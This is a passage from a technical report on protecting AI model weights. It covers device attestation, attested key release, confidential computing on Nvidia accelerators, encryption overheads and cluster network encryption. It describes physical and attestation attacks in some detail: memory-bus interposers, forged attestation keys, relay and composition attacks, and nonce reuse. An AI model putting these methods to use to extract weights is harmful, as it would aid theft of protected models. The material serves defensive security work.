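A server also has to identify itself to the network. On Ethernet, the standard method is IEEE 802.1X. When someone plugs in a new server, the switch blocks everything from that port except login messages, which it passes to an authentication server. The new server presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, ideally one stored in its Trusted Platform Module. The authentication server then tells the switch to open the port and can also specify which part of the network the new server may reach.

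802.1X has two common weak points. Simple equipment such as power meters often can't handle certificates, so operators let it in by network address, which an attacker can copy. 802.1X also checks a device only when it connects, so someone who inserts a small device into the cable can let the real server log in and then send their own traffic through the open port, unless the link is also encrypted.

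InfiniBand, which many training clusters use to connect their servers, doesn't use 802.1X. A central program called the subnet manager controls which ports can communicate, normally using their identification numbers. An operator can make up for the lack of 802.1X by checking each card from inside its server.

### Replacing a network card

Suppose a technician replaces a failed network card in a training server with a spare. When the server starts, its startup firmware accepts the spare only if the manufacturer's certificate is valid, the card's firmware is on the approved list, and the card's identity is on the list of cards assigned to that server.

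The spare card passes the first two tests because its certificates lead back to the manufacturer, it signs the challenge correctly, and its firmware hashes match. But nobody has assigned it to this server, so the startup firmware leaves it switched off and raises an alert. This is correct even though the card is genuine, because an attacker can also buy a genuine card.

To enrol the card, a second employee compares its identity with the record made at delivery and confirms that a repair order exists. The operator's certificate authority then signs a certificate for the card. SPDM lets a device hold several certificate chains, so the card can keep the manufacturer's chain as well. Staff add the card to the server's list and update the server's signed parts list. They also revoke the failed card's certificate, because that card may still contain a working key that somebody could recover after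 it is thrown away. When the server restarts, the exchange runs again and the new card is accepted.

The table compares this with a check of serial numbers alone.

| Card in the slot | Serial number check | SPDM check |
|---|---|---|
| The spare, before enrolment | Refuses it | Refuses it: not on the server's list |
| A counterfeit with the old card's serial number and certificate | Accepts it | Refuses it: can't sign the challenge |
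| The original card with altered firmware | Accepts it | Refuses it: wrong measurement |
| The spare, after enrolment | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| The enrolled spare with a chip tapping its wires | Accepts it | Accepts it |

The last row shows a gap. De Freitas and colleagues want to stop attackers such as a factory worker who solders spy hardware into a laptop. Their system would reject such hardware if it tried to connect as a device, but it would not stop a chip that only listens, because that chip never tries to connect.

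The tests also exposed two practical problems. The first is that when the startup firmware was given the wrong certificate, it refused every device, including the drive, and the operating system couldn't start. A mistake in a fleet's approved list, or deliberate damage to it, could stop a training run in the same way. The second is that the checks end when the operating system takes over. Linux had no record of the refusals and could have switched on a refused device. The patch on the kernel mailing list would let Linux check devices itself, which is one way to close that gap.

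Enrolment is routine work in a large cluster. If 2 percent of half a million parts need replacing each year, staff will enrol about 27 parts a day. They will be tempted to approve every part automatically, which would also approve an attacker's card.

### Checking accelerators

Nvidia's recent data centre accelerators can sign a report of their firmware and settings with a key that traces back to an identity created during manufacture. The owner can send this report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service or run a program on site to check it. Nvidia publishes signed reference values to compare with the report and a list of revoked certificates.

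NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how to verify devices when a model's developer sends encrypted weights to someone else's data centre. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor shields from the host's other software. A verifier sends a random number, and a program in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the accelerator, along with measurements of its own software. The verifier rejects the evidence if it is out of date or shows unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, or revoked certificates. If the evidence passes, a key broker sends the model's decryption key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.

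Google and Amazon offer similar services for their clouds. Google's attestation service checks a confidential virtual machine and issues a signed token, and customers can set Google's key service to decrypt data only for a machine with the right token. On AWS, Amazon's Nitro system signs a document containing a hash of the customer's software, and the AWS key service can check that hash against the customer's policy. In 2025 AWS extended this from small isolated programs to whole virtual machines, including ones with accelerators. The signed document identifies the software a machine started with, but it isn't a report from the accelerator.

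These services suit a customer who wants to keep out other customers or a dishonest administrator. A developer worried about a hostile state has to consider who runs the verifier, because anyone who takes it over can approve every machine. An SL5 network has no outside connections, so its operator would have to run the verifier on site anyway.

Today's accelerators also fall short of the draft SL5 Standard. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues noted that memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected environment in the host's processor. A flaw in that processor would therefore undermine the accelerator's protection. Hardware features take years to develop, so the draft urges AI companies to get involved while vendors are still planning their chips.

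### Releasing the key to the weights

Disk encryption alone doesn't stop an intruder who has an administrator's password. With attested key release, the checkpoint stays encrypted on the storage system, and a key broker gives the decryption key only to a machine that has just proved its identity and what software it is running. An intruder who copies the checkpoint can't read it without the key. *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (Lahiri, 2026) likewise recommends verifying equipment on customers' premises before releasing data, credentials and models to it.

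The whole cluster depends on the broker. If it spends 50 milliseconds on each request, it needs more than ten minutes to serve 12,500 servers one after another, but ten brokers would need about a minute. If the brokers fail, no server can restart. An intruder who controls a broker can take the key without attestation.

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for attested key release. It is meant for a developer whose customer insists on running a model on the customer's own equipment. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the software allowed to unlock them. The model's developer and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it.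 The machine must renew its permission at set intervals or stop running the model and erase its key.

Siddique ran the public demonstration with two requests. The broker released the key for the first, which contained the approved software's measurement, and refused the second, which contained a different one. Both requests used synthetic evidence, generated by software without security hardware, and the key was a placeholder.

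Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the broker and the protected program run in one ordinary Python process in this demonstration. The specification's 91 test cases all pass, but they also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on accelerators. The tests are evidence that the code makes the right decision when it receives genuine measurements, but not that an attacker would be unable to forge the measurements or read the key from memory.

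OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 accelerator and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. That would show that the protocol works with real chips, but not that it can withstand an attack. The company does not claim to have solved the problem of physical attacks. Pogorelec points out that a signature made with a key extracted from a chip looks exactly like a genuine one.

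### Relayed requests

Some attacks work even when every signature is genuine and every random number is new. Suppose an attacker's machine requests the key from the broker. The broker replies with a challenge that the machine can't answer, so the machine forwards it to an approved server elsewhere and passes back the correct answer. A broker that doesn't check whether the answer came from the machine requesting the key would then send the key to the attacker's machine.

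The defence is to tie the answer to the machine that will receive the key. The approved server creates a one-time key pair and includes the public key $p$ in what it signs:

$$\text{evidence} = \mathrm{Sign}(k,\; H(r \,\|\, m \,\|\, p))$$

$k$ is the server's private attestation key, $r$ is the broker's random number and $m$ is the list of measurements. The broker encrypts the weight key with the server's public key, $p$. An attacker can still relay messages, but only the approved server can decrypt the weight key. If the attacker substitutes their own public key, the signature no longer matches.

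The Weight Custody Manifest uses this method, but Siddique acknowledges that its public demonstration doesn't include it. Outsiders who run the demonstration therefore can't test the part of the design that stops relay attacks.

A server with accelerators must also link the processor's evidence to the accelerator's. Otherwise, an attacker could combine evidence from a processor in one building with evidence from an accelerator in another. Including the same random number in both shows that they are equally recent, but doesn't show that they came from the same machine. A better method is to have the approved software on the processor check the accelerator and set up an encrypted session with it, so that the weights go only to the accelerator that passed the check.

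Even then, the approved server might be in the attacker's own laboratory. It could be a genuine machine, bought legally and running the approved software, so the broker would send it the key. The attacker would then have unlimited time and privacy to attack the hardware. Checking each server against a list of the machines the developer owns prevents this, as long as nobody steals one of them.

Response times are a weak clue to a machine's location. Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives within one millisecond can't have come from more than 100 kilometres away. But the device also needs time to sign, and if that time varies by 10 milliseconds, the variation could hide a detour to a machine 1,000 kilometres away.

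### Approved doesn't mean safe

Attestation can confirm that a device runs version 5.2 of its firmware, but not that version 5.2 is free of flaws. The management controllers with AMI's login flaw would have reported approved hashes until somebody found the flaw. Siddique makes the same point about the software that runs the model: if the approved program has a function that exports the weights, it will still have that function after passing attestation.

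Most measurements also describe what the device loaded at startup, so they miss later changes in memory like those in Eclypsium's experiment. SPDM lets devices notify the verifier when a measurement changes, which helps with updates made while the device is running, but not if the device never measures the memory the attacker changed.

Verifying a device's identity still requires trusting its manufacturer. A chip with a hardware trojan can hold a genuine key, run genuine firmware and sign correct measurements. SC-28(3) describes an identity key built in during manufacture as "unforgeable", but this is true only if nobody copied the key in the factory and nobody can extract it later.

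### Keeping the lists up to date

All of these checks depend on lists of approved firmware, known devices and revoked certificates. When an update has reached only half the fleet, each affected part has two valid hashes. If all eight kinds of part in a server are partway through an update, $2^8$, or 256, combinations of hashes are valid. A verifier that checks each part separately needs only 16 approved hashes, while one that checks a single combined hash needs 256.

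If servers that fail a check are kept out of the cluster, errors in the lists reduce the number of servers available for training as well as taking up staff time. If the list is wrong for one part in 1,000, about 490 of 12,500 servers can't join the training run. An operator under pressure to restart a run may turn the checks off, and an attacker could cause errors to try to make this happen.

Revocation involves a similar trade-off between security and keeping the cluster running. If a verifier can't get the latest list of revoked certificates, it can either refuse every device or trust an old list. An isolated cluster's list is always somewhat out of date. If staff bring in a new one each week, a stolen key may keep working for up to a week after the manufacturer revokes it. Revoking one device's certificate affects only that device, but if a thief steals the key of a factory's certificate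 authority, the manufacturer may have to revoke the certificates of every chip the factory has made.

An attacker who can edit the lists doesn't need to break any cryptography, since adding a malicious version's hash to the approved firmware makes that version acceptable everywhere. The SL5 Standard calls for continuous checking of attestations, with logs that reveal tampering. It also requires two people to approve sensitive operations, especially those involving the weights or the keys that protect them. The draft leaves each developer to define exactly which operations these are, including whether changing an approved hash needs a second person.

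## Encryption inside the server and the rack

Once a key broker approves a server, the server receives the key and starts decrypting the model's weights. Their security then depends on which parts of the machine handle them unencrypted. In an ordinary server, nearly every part does. Confidential computing restricts unencrypted weights to fewer parts, so that an intruder who controls the host's operating system, a network card or the management controller can't read them.

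Confidential computing requires support from both the host and the accelerator. The host's processor runs the training software in a confidential virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory with a key the operating system never receives. Intel's version of this technology is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. SGX, an older Intel technology, protects individual programs in a similar way. The accelerator needs its own protected mode, which Nvidia introduced with its Hopper generation (including the H100) and extended in Blackwell (including the B200).

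### From the drive to the cores

The table follows the weights through an ordinary server and through two servers with these protections turned on.

| Where the weights are | Ordinary server | Hopper, protected | Blackwell, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Host memory | Readable | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe, the link from host to accelerator | Readable | Encrypted | Encrypted |
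| Accelerator memory | Readable | Unencrypted, but closed to the host | Unencrypted, but closed to the host |
| Compute cores | Unencrypted | Unencrypted, but closed to the host | Unencrypted, but closed to the host |
| NVLink, between accelerators | Readable | Readable | Encrypted |

Sources disagree about whether data in accelerator memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the weights as encrypted there too, but they measured speed and assumed the memory was secure. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in the manufacturer's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, that the accelerator decrypts data as it moves into protected memory. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, trust this memory because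 it sits inside the chip's package, and the draft SL5 Standard also treats data there as unencrypted. The table follows the last three sources. To read the weights there, an attacker would have to open the package and connect to very fine wiring while the chip was running.

Protected mode also blocks some indirect routes of attack. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the accelerator gives the management controller only basic health readings and disables its debugging port. The host's processor lets devices access only the parts of a confidential virtual machine's memory that the machine has marked as shared. This should block the route Eclypsium took from a network card to a running model, as long as the model runs entirely inside the protected parts.

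### The staging buffer

These rules create a problem for the accelerator, because it can't read the confidential virtual machine's memory either. Hopper's solution is an encrypted staging area, which engineers call a bounce buffer:

1. At startup, the accelerator and its driver, which runs in the confidential virtual machine, agree on a session key.
2. The driver encrypts a block of weights with AES-GCM and copies it to a part of host memory that anyone can read.
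3. The accelerator fetches the block over PCIe, checks its tag and decrypts it into protected memory.
4. Results travel back the same way.

Each message also uses a new counter value:

$$c_i = E(k,\; i,\; m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is message number $i$, $k$ is the session key and $c_i$ is the encrypted result. Two identical blocks of weights encrypt to different results because their counters differ. If an attacker records a message and sends it again, the check fails because the receiver's counter has already advanced.

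The buffer hides the contents of messages but not everything about them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of Nvidia's design, found that the driver encrypts its commands to the accelerator but not the data that organises the queue of commands. An intruder on the host might see when the program sends commands and how many, which is far less serious than reading the weights. The analysis also notes that Nvidia's proprietary components make the rest of the design hard for outsiders to check.

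The bigger drawback is speed. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one processor core encrypts data for each accelerator, which limits transfers to roughly 10 gigabytes per second. In another of their tests, transfers reached only 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 without protection. At these speeds, filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200 would take between 18 and 52 seconds instead of about 4. The delay hardly matters when a server loads a model once and runs it for days, but it is a serious problem if data has to cross the link at every training step.

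### Encrypting the links themselves

Blackwell can do without the staging buffer if the rest of the server also supports two PCIe features. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts traffic in the hardware at each end of the link, so no processor core has to do it. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential virtual machine accept a particular device as trusted and give it direct access to protected memory. IDE without TDISP would protect traffic on the link but would not give the accelerator access to the memory it needs.

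The processor, the accelerator, their firmware and the drivers must all support both features, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described this setup as an available alternative in one place and as a future one in another. A year later, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their B200 server. A buyer should therefore ask for a demonstration on the exact server on order.

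NVLink encryption is further along. Hopper has a mode that protects eight accelerators together but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted, so someone with a probe on those links could still read partial results and, in some training setups, slices of the weights. Blackwell encrypts these links for up to eight accelerators in one confidential virtual machine.

The newest Nvidia systems extend this to the rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, encrypts every bus across 72 accelerators and 36 host processors. Nvidia's sales page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, advertises "near-native performance" at that scale, but Blackwell's training results are a good reason to wait for outside measurements. Google announced in November 2025 that its TPUs could process users' private requests inside protected enclaves, but that service doesn't train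 models.

### What protection costs when a model answers questions

In 2024, a team that included the company Phala Network published an early benchmark of a single H100. Most ordinary requests to a language model slowed by less than about 7 percent, and large models with long inputs barely slowed at all. The accelerator computed as fast as before, and the delay came from moving data over PCIe.

Asad and Grunseid found the same pattern on eight B200s. They ran each workload with protection on and off, on the same machine and disks. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low numbers, but they also published the unflattering ones:

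| Work | Accelerators | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Answering, unmodified software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Answering, patched software | 1 | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Answering at length | 4 | 1.5% |
| Answering at length | 8 | 2.8–3.6% |
| Answering briefly | 8 | 14.4% |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
| Training, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% |

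The inference figures measure lost output, and the training figures measure extra time per step. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parts for each piece of text.

Much of the cost on a single accelerator comes from small commands. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the host may send the accelerator nearly 200 commands. Protection adds about 12 microseconds to each:

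$$\text{added time} \approx n \times 12\ \mu\text{s}$$

With $n = 185$ commands, this predicts 2.2 milliseconds. In a real test with that many commands, the time per step rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Bundling the commands reduces the delay, because the host sends one and the accelerator works through the rest. In a synthetic test, bundling reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

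The 34 to 39 percent loss has a related cause. The software normally copies each finished token back to the host while the accelerator works on the next one, but in protected mode the accelerator has to wait for the copy. A patch moves the copying to a separate worker, which cuts the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. NVIDIA also found only a small loss in its own tests on Blackwell. These results are strong evidence that protection is fast enough for running a finished model, though it may well seem too slow to an operator who installs standard software and turns it on.

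### What it costs to train one

Encryption slows training more because accelerators exchange far more data. On four B200s, it slowed a standard averaging operation by about 16 percent, from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. Better software can't remove this slowdown, although splitting the model differently can reduce the traffic.

The 24 percent figure for 8-bit training may be unreliable because the 8-bit set-up was probably not well tuned. Eight-bit arithmetic should be faster than 16-bit, but in this test each step without protection took 14.5 seconds with 8-bit and 13.95 seconds with 16-bit.

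Lee and colleagues reported much larger slowdowns in 2025. On four accelerators, protected training took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Nvidia had not yet released drivers for this kind of training, so the researchers wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the accelerators' ordinary cores. On a single H100, where they could compare their imitation with actual protected training, its running time was within 16 percent of the true figure.

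They also worked out why the cost grows so quickly. In the common ring method of averaging, each of $n$ accelerators passes pieces of the gradient around a circle. If the software splits the gradient into $k$ batches, the number of cryptographic operations per step is

$$4k(n-1)$$

GPT-2 XL has 142 batches, so four accelerators need $4 \times 142 \times 3 = 1{,}704$ operations. Using fewer, larger batches reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to about 3 times. Blackwell's built-in NVLink encryption causes a far smaller slowdown, which suggests that most of the earlier slowdown came from encrypting in software. The B200 results are the better guide to current hardware, while the 2025 study shows what a developer could expect from accelerators without built-in encryption.

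Neither study measured a training run across many servers, where protection may slow training the most. Network cards normally copy data directly from an accelerator's memory. Asad and Grunseid report that protected mode blocks these transfers, so the data has to go through the staging buffer and the host. At 10 gigabytes per second, the buffer could supply only a fifth of what a 400-gigabit-per-second network card can carry. TDISP would remove this bottleneck if both the accelerator and the network card supported it.

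Even a 13 percent overhead is expensive for a large developer. To finish a run on time, the owner of 100,000 accelerators would need another 13,000, which would cost $390 million at $30,000 each. Engineers also lose some tools, because protected mode disables the detailed performance counters that could leak information. Nvidia offers a development mode that turns the counters back on, and an operator has to make sure this mode is off before loading real weights.

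### Physical attacks since 2021

Researchers have repeatedly tested how much of a server's traffic someone with physical access can read. In the Hermes attack of 2021, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues attached a commercial bus analyser to the PCIe link of an Nvidia graphics card and recorded the traffic while the card ran models that were small by today's standards. From the recordings they rebuilt each model in full, with the same accuracy as the original. The attack needed no flaw in the card because the link carried everything unencrypted. Hopper's encrypted staging buffer would defeat it.

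Later attacks targeted the connection between the host's processor and its memory. They used a small circuit board, called an interposer, that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, 2021 | PCIe link | Commercial bus analyser | Complete models | Nvidia has encrypted the link since Hopper |
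| BadRAM, 2024 | Memory module | $10 | Protected memory on AMD processors | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 memory slot | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX memory, replay of encrypted data | Out of scope |
| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 memory slot | Up to about $1,000 | SGX secrets, including an attestation key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 memory slot and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope, no fix planned by AMD |

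BadRAM and Battering RAM come from overlapping teams. SecurityWeek reported that BadRAM used $10 of equipment to break AMD's protections. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the researchers work. Battering RAM gets past these fixes because its interposer behaves normally while the server starts. Later, at the flip of a switch, it redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls, as The Hacker News (2025) explained. On SGX, this let the researchers read and change whatever they liked.

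WireTap is a passive attack, which Intel (2025) described as building a dictionary that matches encrypted data to its meaning. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) put the cost of the WireTap and Battering RAM interposers at $50 to $1,000.

Both attacks work only on DDR4, an older type of memory that most current AI servers no longer use. TEE.fail works on its successor, DDR5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. The server in the B200 benchmark has Xeon 6 processors, so the attack is a problem for current AI hardware.

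The attacker must fit the interposer and control the operating system's kernel, after which the attack takes about three minutes, according to press coverage quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Even the weakest attacker RAND describes could afford that, though a hobbyist would struggle to get into a guarded data hall.

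### Why equal data shouldn't look equal

None of these three attacks breaks the cipher. WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way server processors use it. To encrypt memory, the processor combines the data $m$ with a key $k$ and the data's address $a$:

$$c = E(k,\; a,\; m)$$

The encryption uses no counter, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, and an eavesdropper records the encrypted values 7F, 91 and 7F. The program must have stored the same word the first and third times. If the eavesdropper knows from other evidence that the first word was "yes", they can infer that the third was too.

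Weights are poor targets for this method because each 16-byte encrypted block holds eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations for a dictionary. Cryptographic programs are more vulnerable because some of them repeatedly look up values in a small table, in a sequence that depends on a secret number. Chuang and colleagues recognised the encrypted table entries and used their sequence to work out the secret number and then the signing key.

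AMD had already tried to stop such attacks. Its newest server processors hide a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory from the software that manages it. That works against an intruder with only a password, but an interposer reads the encrypted data directly from the wires.

The older version of SGX for personal computers didn't have this weakness, because its encryption changed with every write, but it could protect only about 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel gave up both the changing encryption and the defence against replayed data. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that fixing the problem requires changing the processor's hardware, and Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix existing chips with an update. Servers bought today will therefore remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

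### Passing off a false machine as genuine

Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key, the most valuable thing they obtained, from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. On Intel's servers, a single protected program holds this key, which is used to attest both SGX and TDX. With the key, the researchers could sign a report stating that any computer was running any software inside a confidential virtual machine.

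A key broker that trusts such a report would send the key for the weights to an unprotected machine. The attacker would then have the key without needing to decrypt any memory.

Forged evidence from the processor also undermines the accelerator's evidence, because the approved software that should check the accelerator may not be running. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer, presented it as their own computer's, and ran a language model application without any protection.

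Most of their other targets were blockchain services, which let strangers join with their own hardware if its attestation appears valid. A frontier developer can accept only processors on its own list, as Chuang and colleagues also suggest. A key taken from a second-hand server would then be useless. The attacker would have to extract a key from a server with a listed processor, either by getting into the data hall or by reaching the server before delivery.

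*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a later attack that needs no physical access. It uses software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Whoever has this secret can produce a key for any firmware version, and so make a vulnerable machine appear to have the latest fixes. Milan dates from 2021, and few of the newest accelerators will be attached to one. But an attacker could get in through an old Milan storage or management server with access to weights, and the list of approved processors would not exclude it.

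### Whose job is physical security?

Intel and AMD both treat these physical attacks as out of scope for their products. Intel repeated this position in response to TEE.fail, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for not planning any mitigation. Both companies expect data centre operators to keep intruders away from the servers. *TEE Anchor* similarly argues that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack because someone has to install the interposer by hand.

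Nvidia's goal is more ambitious. Its white paper excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks, and says that devices tapping PCIe or DDR memory should not be able to leak data or code. Two months after the August 2025 edition, TEE.fail extracted data by tapping DDR5 memory with second-hand parts. The PCIe protection still looks sound, because AES-GCM uses a new counter for every message. Nvidia has less control over the DDR protection, which depends on Intel's and AMD's memory encryption.

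The vendors' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers and trusts the cloud provider's guards, but less so when the attacker can bribe a technician, as a state agency might. The data centre's owner can make the attack harder by investigating unexplained restarts, since fitting an interposer normally means switching the server off, and by photographing the memory slots, which should reveal the extra board. Checks at startup are less reliable, since Battering RAM was designed to pass them.

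Control SC-49 of the draft SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) requires the accelerator to control which parts of its memory the host can reach, with no way for the host to override this, even with full administrator rights. SC-8(1) requires accelerators in weight enclaves to encrypt everything they send each other. It also requires an accelerator to block the host's access to a region of memory before decrypting data there, and to finish encrypting the data before restoring access. These controls add to the tamper protection that the draft requires wherever the weights are unencrypted.

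Blackwell meets the requirement for encrypted links between accelerators, at least within a server. But its memory isolation depends on a protected environment in the host's processor, which TEE.fail breaks. A developer that bought today's accelerators and turned on every security feature would be well defended against an intruder with an administrator's password, but much less so against one who also had a few minutes of physical access to the server.

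### Taking the host out of the trusted parts

Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, comes closer to what the SL5 Standard asks for. It assumes that the host is hostile and never gives it anything worth stealing. In outline:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights, the data and the compiled programs so that only the accelerator can decrypt them.
2. The host copies the encrypted files to the accelerator.
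3. The accelerator blocks the host's access to that memory and then decrypts the files.
4. The accelerator's firmware checks that each task is the approved one and runs in the approved order.
5. The accelerator encrypts the results before the host can read them.

An interposer on the host's memory would record only data encrypted with a key that the host never has. Forging an attestation from the host's processor would not help an attacker either, because the design does not require one. Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly ran on the design with little loss of speed.

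The fourth step deals with an attack that signatures alone don't stop, because the host still tells the accelerator what to do next. One approved program might copy data from one part of memory to another, while a second sends the contents of an output area to the host. Both are harmless in normal use, but a malicious host could use the first to copy weights into the output area and the second to retrieve them. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

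They also suggest that a developer could reduce the risk without waiting for a manufacturer by combining many small operations into a few large programs and verifying that none of them can leak data, alone or in sequence. The host would then have fewer pieces to rearrange. This would create more work for the developer's engineers, who would have to repeat the verification whenever they changed a program.

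Training may suit this kind of checking because it repeats nearly the same sequence of operations at every step. But researchers change their code often, and each change needs a new approved sequence. Under Ascend-CC, the accelerator itself remains a target, so it needs the tamper protection that the SL5 Standard requires. Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions whether suitable accelerators will be available in time and whether such checks are practical for training and for research on a model's inner workings.

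## Encrypting traffic across the cluster network

The links inside a rack connect at most a few dozen accelerators, so thousands of servers training one model have to exchange data over the scale-out network. Operators normally leave this network unencrypted for speed.

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) lists four ways of splitting up training that produce traffic on the cluster network. In data parallelism, groups of accelerators average their gradients at each step. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next group. Tensor parallelism, which splits a single layer, also produces activation traffic, as does expert parallelism, which sends each piece of text to the accelerators that hold the relevant part of a mixture-of-experts model. Slices of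 the weights and whole checkpoints may cross the network too, although checkpoints often travel over a separate storage network.

| Traffic | What an eavesdropper could learn | What a false sender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | How the weights are changing, sometimes details of the training data | Push the weights in a chosen direction |
| Activations | Hints about the data and the model | Corrupt the results for one batch |
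| Weight slices | The weights themselves | Make accelerators compute with the wrong weights |
| Checkpoints | The complete model | Plant an altered model that the next restart loads |

An eavesdropper might be able to copy a model's weights without waiting for a checkpoint. In runs where servers fetch each layer's weights just before using them, one server may receive nearly the whole model in every step, unless the run also divides the layers between servers. Two terabytes of weights take 20 seconds to pass through an 800-gigabit-per-second connection. The eavesdropper would still have to store the data and get it out of the building.

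A false sender needs to send far less, and small errors in the gradients would be hard to notice.

### Writing straight into another machine's memory

When an ordinary message arrives at a server, the network card passes it to the operating system, which can check it against firewall rules before giving it to a program. At 800 gigabits per second, a 4,096-byte packet arrives every 41 nanoseconds, which is too fast for the operating system to handle each one. Training clusters therefore use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network card writes incoming data straight into the memory of a program or an accelerator.

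The receiving program first registers a region of memory with its network card and gets a number called a remote key. It gives the key and the memory address to the sending program, which includes both when it sends data. The receiving card checks the key and writes the data to that address, bypassing the host's firewall and security software.

A remote key authorizes access but doesn't encrypt anything. The sender transmits it unencrypted, so anyone who intercepts the traffic can read the key.

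*ReDMArk* (2021), by Benjamin Rothenberger, Konstantin Taranov and colleagues at ETH Zurich, showed how weak this protection could be. Some network cards issued remote keys in predictable patterns, so an attacker could guess a key without reading any traffic. The researchers injected packets that appeared to come from another machine, accessed memory without permission and disrupted connections. Card makers can prevent guessing by choosing keys at random, but an attacker who can read the traffic can still get the key.

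### InfiniBand's keys

InfiniBand has several kinds of key, which NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* compares to access tokens. A management key stops unauthorised machines from changing a device's settings. Partition keys divide the network into groups, and a device can communicate only within its own groups. A queue key protects one type of short message. Memory keys, including the remote key, control access to memory.

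NVIDIA says these keys "don't encrypt data", so someone who taps a cable can read everything on it, including the partition and remote keys.

The keys are more useful against an intruder who has taken over a server's operating system. Network cards and switches enforce them in hardware, and Nvidia says even an administrator on a compromised server can't override them. That protection depends on the card being intact, which operators can't assume, because Lyakhov was able to install malicious startup code on an Nvidia BlueField-3 card.

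An identification number, like a serial number, is much weaker evidence of a device's identity than a signed challenge, although NVIDIA also says that the numbers built into its devices make impersonation "nearly impossible". Operators can make impersonation harder by listing which device belongs on which port, as NVIDIA recommends.

### One packet, encrypted

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025), an industry group that is adapting Ethernet for AI clusters, includes an optional encryption layer in its specification. It uses AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. A packet of gradients would go through these steps:

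1. The sending card adds one to its packet counter. It combines the counter with its own identification number to make a 96-bit value, called a nonce, that it has never used with this key.
2. It encrypts the gradients and most of the transport headers. The network address stays readable because switches need it, and so does the counter because the receiver needs it.
3. It calculates a 16-byte tag from the encrypted data and selected readable headers, and attaches it to the packet.
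4. Switches forward the packet without decrypting it.
5. The receiving card recalculates the tag. If the result is different, somebody has changed the packet or used the wrong key, and the card discards it.
6. The card decrypts the packet and checks its sequence number, to see whether the same packet has arrived before.
7. It writes the gradients to memory.

The counter must never repeat under the same key. AES-GCM uses the key $k$ and the nonce $n$ to generate a stream of random-looking bits, $S(k, n)$, and combines it with the message $m$:

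$$c = m \oplus S(k, n)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. If two packets use the same nonce, they also use the same stream, which cancels out:

$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = m_1 \oplus m_2$$

If two packets are encrypted with the same key and nonce, an eavesdropper who knows that the first contained only zeros, perhaps as padding, can read the second in full. Repeating a nonce can also let an attacker forge authentication tags.

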